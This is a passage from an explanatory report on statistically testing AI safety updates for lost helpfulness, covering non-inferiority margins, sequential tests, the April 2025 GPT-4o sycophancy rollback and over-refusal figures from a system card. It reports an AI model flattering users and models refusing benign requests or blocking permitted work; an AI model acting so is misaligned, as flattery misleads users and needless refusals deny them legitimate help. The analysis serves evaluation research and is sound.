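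Because guardrails must all pass, they need more power but not a stricter significance level. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable risk of missing a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. With two guardrails and an overall power target of 80%, each test needs about 93% power, and the trial in the last example grows from 11,100 users per arm to about 17,800. In their simulation of five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a good change passed the full rule 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them.

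The third condition can block a safety update whose loss in helpfulness is acceptable. With 100,000 users in each arm, an update that truly loses half a point would almost always pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin, but it would also almost always test as significantly worse, so Spotify's rule would block it. Schultzberg and colleagues intend the condition as a guard against margins that are too wide. But if the developer has already decided, for good reasons, that users can bear a loss of up to 1 point, it makes more sense to test whether the loss exceeds that margin and to use that test as the alarm in the rollback rule.

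Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* reports that the company rolled back 42% of its experiments after a guardrail metric got worse. According to InfoQ (2025), a software news site, Spotify classes a neutral result with too little data as "unpowered" and does not count the experiment as informative.

### Checking the results more than once

A live trial produces new data every day, and the developer has to check them for signs that the update is hurting people. But an ordinary test limits false passes to 5% only if the developer looks once, at the end. If the true loss equals the margin, and the developer checks ten times at even intervals and releases the update as soon as it passes, the chance of a false pass is about 17%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals stop being valid when people monitor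 them continuously to make decisions.

Sequential tests fix this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. In a group sequential test, the developer plans a total sample and divides the 5% risk of wrongly passing the update among the looks. Under one common schedule, the risk used so far grows with the cube of the share of data collected. Halfway through, the developer has used only an eighth of the 5%, so the trial can stop there only if the result clears the margin by about 2.5 standard errors. If the trial continues to the end with no other looks, the final result must clear the margin by about 1.66 standard errors, slightly more than the usual 1.645.

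An always-valid test allows any number of looks at the data and needs no planned sample size, but it is less powerful than a group sequential test. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares them in a simulation with 14 looks. When the planned sample size was right, the group sequential test detected a real effect 90% to 93% of the time, compared with 67% to 72% for the always-valid tests. However, the group sequential test's false positive rate rose to about 7% when the trial took in more people than planned. Spotify estimates that group sequential bounds need a few percent more data, while always-valid methods can need as much as 50% more.

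A developer can keep most of a test's statistical power by checking for harm repeatedly but testing for success only at the end. Spotify's *Sequential Tests* recommends using sequential tests to catch damage early and an ordinary test of the main measures at the end. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a guardrail metric with up to 100 checks for deterioration before the final non-inferiority test. Power fell only from 80.1% to 79.3%, and false passes became slightly rarer.

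Such an alarm works quickly when the damage is large. If 800 users enter each arm every day and the update's true loss is 5 points, a group sequential test against a 1-point margin will usually trigger a rollback by the fourth day. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect that stopped them, so the developer should treat the estimated loss with caution.

### What users' behaviour reveals

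Grading whole conversations is slow, so developers also track signals that users produce while using the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns among the measures in the company's small trials.

Ratings and side-by-side choices measure whether people like an answer, and people like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers, meaning ones that flatter users or take their side, 9% higher in quality than other answers. They also rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue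 with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice.

User ratings are biased against candid models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with an objective persona got a mean satisfaction score of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. Users also trusted it less, though they exchanged about as many messages with it. A chatbot can therefore get fewer thumbs-up ratings after an update that makes it less flattering, even if it is just as useful.

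Rephrasing is a better sign of over-refusal, because someone who gets an unnecessary refusal will often ask again in other words. Software can search for rephrased requests, but it detects dissatisfaction poorly because most of what users feel doesn't appear in their messages in a form it can recognize. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) compared users' messages with the users' own reports of whether they were dissatisfied. Users reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of cases. On a standard measure of detection, where random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%, the best models scored up to 15 points above guessing.

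An update can also distort the measure of user satisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sorts programmers' follow-up messages into satisfied, unsatisfied and "cannot judge", which suits cases such as a user pasting in a new error message without comment. It treats an apology in the model's next answer as one sign of dissatisfaction. If a safety update trained the model to apologise less, this sign would appear less often, and users would seem more satisfied even if they weren't.

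Abandonment is even harder to interpret, since a person may close the app because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company watches whether people come back. A chatty style can inflate time spent more easily than return visits, but people also come back to things that are bad for them.

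A safety update may rightly lower some of these measures. People who wanted help with a scam will press thumbs-down when they stop getting it. Someone who talked to the chatbot for six hours a day may talk for two if it stops encouraging them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe such a case in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than its predecessor, and experts agreed that it was safer. Some users found it cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5%. If OpenAI had required non-inferiority on daily use, it might have blocked a safety improvement because of a drop in use that the improvement was supposed to cause.

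A developer could also excuse an update that made the product worse by calling the drop in ratings healthy. Before the trial, it should therefore write down which drops it expects and why, and which ones would block the release. It can then check whether its explanation holds. If the lost thumbs-up ratings come from people with harmful requests, ratings on benign requests should hold steady. For this check to work, whoever sorts the requests must not see which version answered them. The release decision should still rest on graded answers to benign requests.

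### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failed release tested most of the methods in this section, although it was not a safety update. By spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, had already been through several major updates. The next one combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

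According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions and gave the best few to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The company's offline evaluations also looked good.

The remaining check was OpenAI's informal "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them felt that HH was slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific their concerns were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation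 for it in 2022.

OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finishing it on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

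OpenAI did not give the size of the A/B test in its account, but a larger test would not have helped. Users preferred HH and returned more often, so a trial ten times the size would have shown the same results with narrower confidence intervals. HH would easily have passed a non-inferiority test on thumbs ratings or return visits, and a superiority test too. These measures had no assay sensitivity for HH's flattery, which raised scores instead of lowering them.

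A positive control would have exposed this. OpenAI could have told the baseline model to flatter people, shown its responses to a panel of volunteers and checked whether the ratings fell. The sycophancy experiments described above suggest that the ratings would have risen. A developer who knows this beforehand can add a measure that detects flattery, such as the share of bad business plans that the model praises.

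The version OpenAI rolled back to was also a suspect baseline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those included the restored March version, which OpenAI kept for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with that version could show only whether sycophancy had got worse. The average user's experience also could not reveal harm to the most vulnerable. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about eight people in a test arm of 11,100.

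OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a software developer's commentary on the episode, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on "vibe checks".

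### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

The live trial of GPT-4o measured the wrong thing. Anthropic's problems in the summer of 2025 came from faults in the equipment that runs its models, which no comparison of model versions would have caught. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic then increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. Two more bugs began on 25 August and corrupted the choice of words, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers.

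Users noticed that answers had got worse, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a task after a glitch. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The user reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic made its first fixes in early September and completed the last on 18 September.

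Such a fault can lower the overall success rate by less than the margin. Early on, 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so even if all of them had failed, the overall rate would have dropped by at most 0.8 points. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to keep reaching it. About 30% of the people using Anthropic's coding tool had at least one message misrouted, and for some of them the product was much worse for days.

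Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the live system. Any developer can do the same by sending a fixed set of requests through the public product every day during and after a staged release.

### What impressions and complaints can establish

In both episodes, people noticed a problem that did not show up in the numbers. A complaint with an example attached can prove that a fault exists, and can often show what kind it is. For instance, a single English answer with Thai characters in it is enough to prove a fault without a significance test. Expert testers can likewise identify faults of style from a handful of conversations, because these faults tend to appear in most answers.

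Neither source can show how common a fault is. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o for good. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day. Those users may have lost something that mattered to them, but the volume of protest did not show how much the average user had lost. Complaints also rise and fall with news coverage, and people who expect a new version to be worse will find evidence that it is.

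A lack of complaints from live users is weak evidence that the update has not made the model less helpful. Someone who gets a needless refusal about a medicine may close the app without complaining, and users won't complain about an omission they haven't noticed. A lack of complaints from testers is equally weak evidence, because a few experts will not try the requests that pharmacists and Yoruba speakers make.

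An expert's unease about an update is more informative if experts rarely feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. A developer can measure how often they do by recording testers' verdicts before every release and comparing them with what happened later. It can also ask testers to compare the old and updated versions without telling them which is which. If ten testers worked separately and chose at random, nine or more would pick the updated version as more flattering only about 1% of the time. Such a result would establish a real difference in style, but not whether it harms anyone.

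OpenAI described its decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of subjective impressions. It could also have delayed the launch to measure whether those impressions were right. Testers who feel that a model is too eager to please can write a few hundred prompts that invite flattery, and graders can score both versions' answers without knowing which version wrote which. When users complain during a rollout, the developer should likewise reproduce the fault, count how often it occurs in a random sample of traffic, and add a test for it before the next update.

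## Analysing the results and deciding whether to release

Suppose a company retrains its chatbot and adds a filter to stop it from writing scam messages. Before anyone scores the updated version, the company saves a timestamped plan.

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| System | The app on consumer plans with its new weights and filter, against the app as it was on 2 November |
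| Requests | 6,400 from October's traffic, drawn at random, one per user |
| Primary measure | Share of requests that get a usable answer, according to graders who don't know which version wrote it |
| Margin | 2 points, at the 5% level |
| Blocked requests | A block is a failure, and a rerouted request gets the score of the answer the user would see |
| Missing grades | A success for the baseline and a failure for the updated version |
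| Safety measure | Share of 1,000 requests for scam messages that get real help, which must fall by more than 5 points |
| Decision rule | Start the live trial if both tests pass, and otherwise keep the baseline until the company has chosen a response |

The discordance rate was 12% in a pilot, and the company's earlier safety updates lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points. With 6,400 requests, an update with that loss would pass about 81% of the time.

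The rule for missing grades is deliberately harsh. The European Medicines Agency warns that filling in missing data in both groups from the same distribution makes the groups look more alike, which favours a new treatment that is actually worse.

Keeping the old model by default follows *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026). They simulated an update that lost slightly too much on one of 32 kinds of task. A rule that releases an update unless it detects harm released this one in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority rule. But on a public digits dataset, their procedure kept the old model every time because the tests had too little power. With a safety update, keeping the old model also means it goes on helping scammers, so the company shouldn't delay its decision for long.

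### A pass with a real loss

The updated version loses 420 requests that the baseline handled and gains 340 that the baseline failed.

net loss = (420 − 340) / 6,400 = 1.25 points

standard error = √(760 − 80²/6,400) / 6,400 = 0.43 points

upper bound = 1.25 + 1.645 × 0.43 = 1.96 points

The bound is below the company's limit of 2 points, so the data rule out a loss that large and the update passes. The loss relative to the baseline is still statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.004 on McNemar's test.

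This is a narrow pass. Three more lost requests would have pushed the bound above 2 points. At the 2.5% level that drug regulators use, the bound is 2.09 points and the update fails. The company chose the 5% level in advance, so the pass stands, but readers should see both figures. An honest summary would be:

*The update makes the chatbot slightly less helpful. We estimate that one more everyday request in 80 will fail. Our test ruled out a loss of 2 points, the limit we set beforehand, but only just.*

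The company should not write that helpfulness "held steady" or was "statistically equivalent". The second phrase would be accurate, since the update also passes an equivalence test (the 90% interval runs from 0.54 to 1.96 points), but most readers would take it to mean that nothing had changed.

Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, examined 182 non-inferiority comparisons from five leading medical journals. In 3 of them, the new treatment was significantly worse but still counted as non-inferior. In another 15, it was significantly worse but the official verdict was "inconclusive". One of those 15 compared antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, using a margin of 24 points. Antibiotics failed 27 points more often, with a 95% interval from 21 to 33. The trial's report gave only a one-sided interval, which left out the lower bound of 21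 and so hid that antibiotics were significantly worse.

Aberegg and colleagues suggest declaring the old treatment superior whenever it is significantly better, however small the difference. As a release rule, this would block any safety update with a detectable loss of helpfulness, even one that users could easily tolerate. But their advice to always publish two-sided intervals is sound and takes no extra effort.

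### Why the decision needs a safety test

A filter that never blocks anything would pass this helpfulness test more than 99% of the time. Passing is therefore worth little unless the update also makes the product safer. Hong and colleagues say the non-inferiority test suits a new model that has an advantage its score doesn't capture, such as lower cost. Aberegg and colleagues could neither find a stated advantage of the new treatment nor infer one in 11% of the trials they reviewed.

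In the company's safety test, the baseline gave real help with 140 of the 1,000 scam requests, and the updated version did so with 60. The update fixed 95 cases and introduced 15 new ones, a net reduction of 8 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.0 point, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the reduction is 6.3 points. This is above the 5 points set in the plan, so the update passes this test. Because the update must pass both tests, each can use the full 5% significance level.

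Passing both tests does not oblige the company to release the update. The European Medicines Agency likewise says that meeting the margin does not automatically settle whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The company still has to look at small groups and run the live trial. It should also repeat the safety test with new prompts, because scammers will reword their requests once the old wording stops working.

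### When the result is inconclusive or a failure

The table shows the result above and two others that the same 6,400 requests might have produced.

| Lost | Gained | Net loss | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 340 | 1.25 points | 0.54 to 1.96 | Pass |
| 440 | 330 | 1.72 points | 1.01 to 2.43 | Inconclusive |
| 520 | 320 | 3.13 points | 2.38 to 3.87 | Clear failure |

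More data would be a waste of money after a clear failure, but may help after an inconclusive result, depending on the true loss. For 80% power, a new test needs about 13,200 requests if the true loss is 1.25 points, and about 94,000 if it is the observed 1.72 points.

The company can't keep adding requests until the update passes, because that makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the company tests an update that truly loses 2 points on 6,400 requests. If the update fails and the company adds another 6,400 requests, then analyses all 12,800 together, the overall chance of a false pass rises from 5% to about 8%. A plan can allow for a second batch by requiring the result to clear the margin by 1.875 standard errors in each analysis, instead of 1.645. Under that rule, even the 1.25-point result would have needed the second batch, because its bound would have been 2.06 points, just over the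 2-point margin.

If the plan has no such rule, Zhang and colleagues treat any further test as a new attempt that needs new data. A bad update has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two separate attempts, so the company should report how many attempts it made.

Regulators disagree about enlarging a trial partway through. The FDA suggests monitoring the overall event rate, without seeing which group is ahead, and adding patients if the rate is unexpectedly low. The European Medicines Agency warns that even this can substantially increase false passes. A company that wants to check the discordance rate midway should first simulate its exact rule for enlarging the test to see how often a bad update would pass.

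*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a method that lets a developer stop labelling after any human label. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and, each time a person labels a request, bets against a claim such as "the loss is at least 2 points". The analyst rejects the claim once the money reaches 40 units. If the claim is true, the bets cannot make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40.

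A model judge helps choose which requests people label. Rarely labelling the requests on which the judge is confident would make evidence build up slowly, because a mistake by the judge on one of them would count so heavily that the analyst could place only small bets. Zhou and colleagues therefore label each request with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. In their experiments, this took fewer labels than the alternatives. The conclusion covers only the pool of requests the developer started with, so the pool has to be large enough to represent everyday traffic.

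The company can also narrow the update. Suppose many of the lost requests were for invoices and payment reminders, which resemble scam messages. The company could retrain the filter to allow these requests. It would then have to test the narrower version on fresh requests, because it designed that version to fix failures on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated what happens when a developer tests 100 candidates on the same data and releases any that passes. Every candidate lost 2.05 points, which is over the limit of 2, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Real variants of one filter would resemble each other more than these candidates did, so the rate would be lower, but it would still exceed 5%.

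A company that expects a broad filter to fail can prepare several filters and test them in a fixed order, from narrowest to broadest, stopping at the first failure. It may then release the broadest filter that passed.

Releasing the update to only some users makes sense when those users account for most of the harm. For example, if new accounts send most of the scam requests, the company could apply the update only to them. If they make up a tenth of traffic, a 3.1-point drop in their success rate would lower the overall rate by only about 0.3 points. New users would still experience the full 3.1-point drop, so the company should publish their figure as well as the average.

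Finally, the company can release an update that failed and be open about it. For the clear failure in the table, the notice might read:

*This update failed our helpfulness test. About one more everyday request in 32 will go wrong. We are releasing it because it more than halves the help our chatbot gives to scammers, and we are working on a narrower filter.*

### Changing the margin after the test

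The failed update would have passed with a margin of 4 points. *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (2000), from what is now the European Medicines Agency, notes that someone who has seen the data can always find a margin that gives a pass. If the company widened its margin now, the test would no longer limit false passes to 5%.

Readers may still apply their own margins. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, keeps its preregistered margin of 2 points for every later comparison of accuracy. It also recommends a smaller margin for people for whom a wrong action is especially harmful, and its analysis scripts let readers set the margin.

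A company may then test whether the update is better than the baseline by setting the margin to zero. Suppose the updated version had failed on 310 requests that the baseline handled successfully, and succeeded on 400 that the baseline failed. The success rate would have risen by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.2, and the company could have claimed that the update made the chatbot more helpful.

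The company can also claim superiority without correcting for multiple tests, provided it tests for superiority only after the update has passed the non-inferiority test. An update that is worse than the baseline by more than the margin will pass the non-inferiority test at most 5% of the time. If an update is within the margin but no better than the baseline, the only possible false claim is superiority, and the superiority test limits the chance of that to 5% as well. The European Medicines Agency (then called EMEA) accepted this reasoning in a 2000 document. The agency's draft guideline, which will replace that document, also requires the sponsor to specify both aims in advance.

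A failed superiority test is much harder to turn into a non-inferiority pass. The FDA rejects such a claim if the margin was not set before the results were known. Careless grading is another problem, because it makes superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier.

### The Bayesian alternative

The 5% limit applies to how often a bad update would pass. A manager usually wants to know how likely it is that this particular update is bad, and that probability can be very different. Suppose nine in ten of a team's updates lose exactly 2 points and the rest lose 0.9. More than a third of the updates that pass the company's test would then be bad.

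A Bayesian analysis calculates the probability that the loss is below the margin. It starts with a prior, which describes what the analyst believed about the loss before the test, and updates it with the data. The table uses three priors. Under the flat prior, all losses are equally plausible. The other two are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 point. One is centred on 0.9 points, the loss from earlier updates, and the more sceptical one is centred on 2 points.

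| Prior | 420 lost, 340 gained | 440 lost, 330 gained | 520 lost, 320 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95.9% | 74% | 0.6% |
| Earlier updates | 97.9% | 85% | 3% |
| Sceptical | 94.5% | 72% | 1% |

With the flat prior, the 95.9% is one minus the p-value of the non-inferiority test. If the company required a probability of 95%, the narrow pass would still count as a pass with the flat prior or the one based on earlier updates, but not with the sceptical one. The company therefore has to choose and justify its prior in advance, as it does with its margin.

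Drug regulators are becoming more open to this approach. In 2016 the FDA had little experience of Bayesian non-inferiority trials of new drugs and asked sponsors to discuss them early. It has since issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA expects sponsors to define success by a posterior probability (one calculated after seeing the data), to justify their prior, and to check beforehand how often the rule would give wrong answers. The last check matters here because, with a 95% threshold, an update that truly loses 2 points would pass about 9% of the time with the prior from earlier updates and about 4% of the time with the sceptical prior.

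The same analysis can weigh the loss of helpfulness against the gain in safety. Suppose the product handles a million requests a day, including 1,000 for scam messages. An 8-point reduction prevents 80 harmful answers a day. With the flat prior, the expected loss of 1.25 points means about 12,500 extra failures a day, or 156 for each harmful answer prevented. If the safety gain were the same, the inconclusive result would mean 215 extra failures per harmful answer prevented, and the clear failure 391. A company that would accept up to 200 extra failures to prevent one harmful answer would release only the first of these updates. If its limit were 400, it would release all three.

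This is closer to the decision a manager faces, because nothing special happens to users when the loss passes 2 points. But if harm rises in proportion to the loss, the decision depends only on the expected loss, however uncertain that estimate is. With a flat prior, a test of 100 requests that found no net loss would give an expected harm of zero and favour release, so the company could again benefit from testing too little.

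The non-inferiority test is the better basis for a public claim because outsiders can check it without accepting the company's prior. The cost calculation is more useful for deciding what to do after an inconclusive or failed result.

### A reporting form

Medicine has long had standard checklists for reporting trials, most recently the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Singh proposes a five-line checklist for comparing similar models: declaring a margin, running the paired test at that margin, reporting how many individual results changed, comparing the sample size with the number required, and releasing the result for each test item.

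A report on a safety update needs a few more lines, including the safety result and the reason for the margin. Aberegg and colleagues found no reason given for the margin in 58% of the trials they reviewed. It also helps to state which other margins would have led to the same conclusion, as *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) does for its 3-point margin.

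A chart showing the interval and the margin makes a false claim of non-inferiority easy to spot. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* found such a chart in fewer than a quarter of the studies it reviewed. One trial claimed non-inferiority although its published interval crossed the margin, possibly because of a typing error.

The company can publish each result without the text of the user's request, which it can't make public, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. It can also have an independent auditor regrade a random sample. The completed form for the invented update might look like this.

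| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Public since 3 November, before scoring began; no changes |
| Attempts | First test of this update |
| Comparison | Consumer app with new weights and filter, against the app of 2 November |
| Requests | 6,400 from October's traffic, one per user; about 6,130 needed for 80% power with a true loss of 0.9 points |
| Measure | Usable answers, with human graders who could not see the version |
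| Check of the measure | Replacing 5% of the baseline's answers with refusals lowered its score by 4.1 points, as expected |
| Margin and reason | 2 points at the 5% level; a user panel and outside experts set the limit |
| Counts | Both succeeded 4,820; lost 420; gained 340; both failed 820 |
| Blocked or ungraded | 85 blocks, all failures; 6 ungraded pairs, all losses |
| Net loss | 1.25 points; 90% interval 0.54 to 1.96; 95% interval 0.41 to 2.09 |
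| Verdict | Pass, as with any margin above 1.96 points; significantly worse than the baseline |
| Safety | Help with scams fell from 14.0% to 6.0%; lower bound on the reduction 6.3 points, against a required 5 |
| Data | Result for every request, without text; an auditor regraded 300 pairs |
| Decision | Live trial with 20,000 users on each version |

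## What developers' release reports show

The completed form in the last section describes an invented update, but five of its questions also apply to real release reports. Did the developer declare a margin in advance? Were the requests typical of everyday use? Did the developer test the whole product, including its filters? Did it publish sample sizes and intervals? Could an outsider rerun the test?

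The closest thing to a systematic answer is Singh's audit of claims that a compressed model matched its original. Singh set the audit's rules before applying them, then collected 17 claims from research papers, the pages that accompany released models and vendors' documentation. One claim turned out to fall outside the rules. None of the other 16 came with a margin stated in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks on which the claim rested, although three came with such results for other tasks. Five had too little detail for Singh to assess them numerically.

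Users of a model advertised with "negligible degradation" can't check whether it has lost anything that matters. It may well not have, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

One of Singh's experiments shows that close scores can be weak evidence of equivalence. It compared versions of a model compressed by two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but on 9.1% of the problems only the GPTQ version succeeded, and on 8.5% only the AWQ version did. At that rate of disagreement, Singh's formula requires 2,730 problems to show equivalence within 2 points. Both methods also rely on a small sample of text to tune the compression, and in 5 of 8 such comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher.

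The audit did not cover safety updates. In reports on these updates, developers seldom claim that the safer model is equivalent to the old one, and instead publish refusal rates.

### Over-refusal in the Fable 5.1 system card

A system card is a report, mostly about risks, that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of over-refusal, in which Anthropic gave each model benign prompts on sensitive subjects and counted how often it declined to engage. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic also gave each model a matching set of harmful prompts and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. It ran both sets through the API with no system instructions, and again on claude.ai, its consumer app, with the app's instructions.

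| Model | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.59% (± 0.08) | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |

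On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's refusal rate on these prompts was 0.25 percentage points lower than Fable 5's. Even if the ± figures are standard errors, which is the more cautious reading, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the change is still a fall of about 0.09 points. Fable 5.1 would therefore have passed a non-inferiority test on this measure with any margin, including zero. The share of harmless responses on claude.ai hardly changed, and the same calculation rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

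The table doesn't give the number of prompts, but readers can estimate it from the ± figures. A rate of 0.34% ± 0.06 points implies about 9,000 independent answers if the ± figure is a standard error, or about 36,000 if it is the half-width of a 95% interval. Either is plenty for this comparison. Anthropic warns that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating the evaluation, so it is safer to compare models within one card than across two.

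The API results are less clearly good. Over-refusal fell from 0.01% to zero, but harmless responses also fell, by 2.3 points compared with Fable 5. A model that had become more willing to answer everything would show the same pattern. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to prompts about illegal substances, where the model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. It adds that its grading is deliberately strict. Even so, a reader who saw only the over-refusal column would miss the drop in harmless responses. A refusal rate of zero is also little evidence of whether slightly harder prompts would have revealed a loss of helpfulness, for the reasons given earlier about saturated tests.

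### What the app's instructions cost

The same table also lets readers compare the API with claude.ai, which Anthropic doesn't discuss. Both use the same weights, but claude.ai adds system instructions, so comparing them tests one kind of safety update. For Fable 5.1, the instructions raised the rate of harmless responses by 4.86 points and the rate of over-refusal by 0.34 points.

Users send far more benign requests on sensitive subjects than harmful ones. If the ratio were 100 to 1, then for each harmful response the instructions prevented, they would add about 7 needless refusals in Fable 5.1, 17 in Opus 5, 22 in Fable 5 and 38 in Sonnet 5. The ratio is a guess, but the order of the four models doesn't depend on it.

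Whether these increases are acceptable depends on how common sensitive prompts are. The limit suggested earlier allows over-refusal to double or rise by 5 in 10,000 benign requests, whichever is larger. Among sensitive prompts alone, Fable 5.1's rise of 34 in 10,000 is far above that limit. But if sensitive prompts made up a tenth of benign requests, and the model never refused the rest, the overall rise would be 3.4 in 10,000 for Fable 5.1, just inside the limit, and 5.8 for Fable 5, just outside it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether either model meets the limit without knowing what share of benign requests is sensitive.

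An overall refusal rate also may not reveal a higher rate in one language or policy area. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts and every refusal on claude.ai were in one language, speakers of that language would see a refusal rate of about 2.4%. Results by language and policy area would show whether refusals were concentrated in this way.

### The filters the refusal test left out

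Anthropic ran the over-refusal test without the extra safety filters it applies in production, which is the test's biggest limitation. This is a reasonable way to study the model, but users of Fable 5.1 get the filters too. When Fable 5 launched in June, its filters triggered fallback in under 5% of sessions by Anthropic's count, while the model's over-refusal rate in the table is 0.59%. The two figures count different things, but the filters plausibly hindered users more than the refusals did.

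Anthropic tested the cybersecurity filter separately. It sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as writing secure code or patching a known flaw. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. ("Safety margin" here means a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway, and has nothing to do with the margin of a non-inferiority test.)

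This is better evidence about ordinary use than the refusal test, because real users wrote the requests. But it covers only one kind of work, and a language model classified which sessions were benign. If that model makes some of the same mistakes as the filter, it will label some wrongly blocked sessions as correct blocks.

The cleanest measure of the filters' effect is the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. According to paddo, this was the first time Anthropic had put both products in one table. The tasks are public, so outsiders can at least rerun the Fable 5.1 part of the comparison. But command-line work is a small part of what most people ask for, so the gap, like the 0.34% figure, is not an estimate of the loss in everyday use.

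Each of these tests answers some of the five questions well. But Anthropic gives no limit on acceptable loss of helpfulness for any of the results, so readers can see how the products differ but can't tell whether Anthropic would have held either of them back.

### Refusals on production traffic

Anthropic's earlier research on filters came closer to testing everyday use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On real traffic from claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

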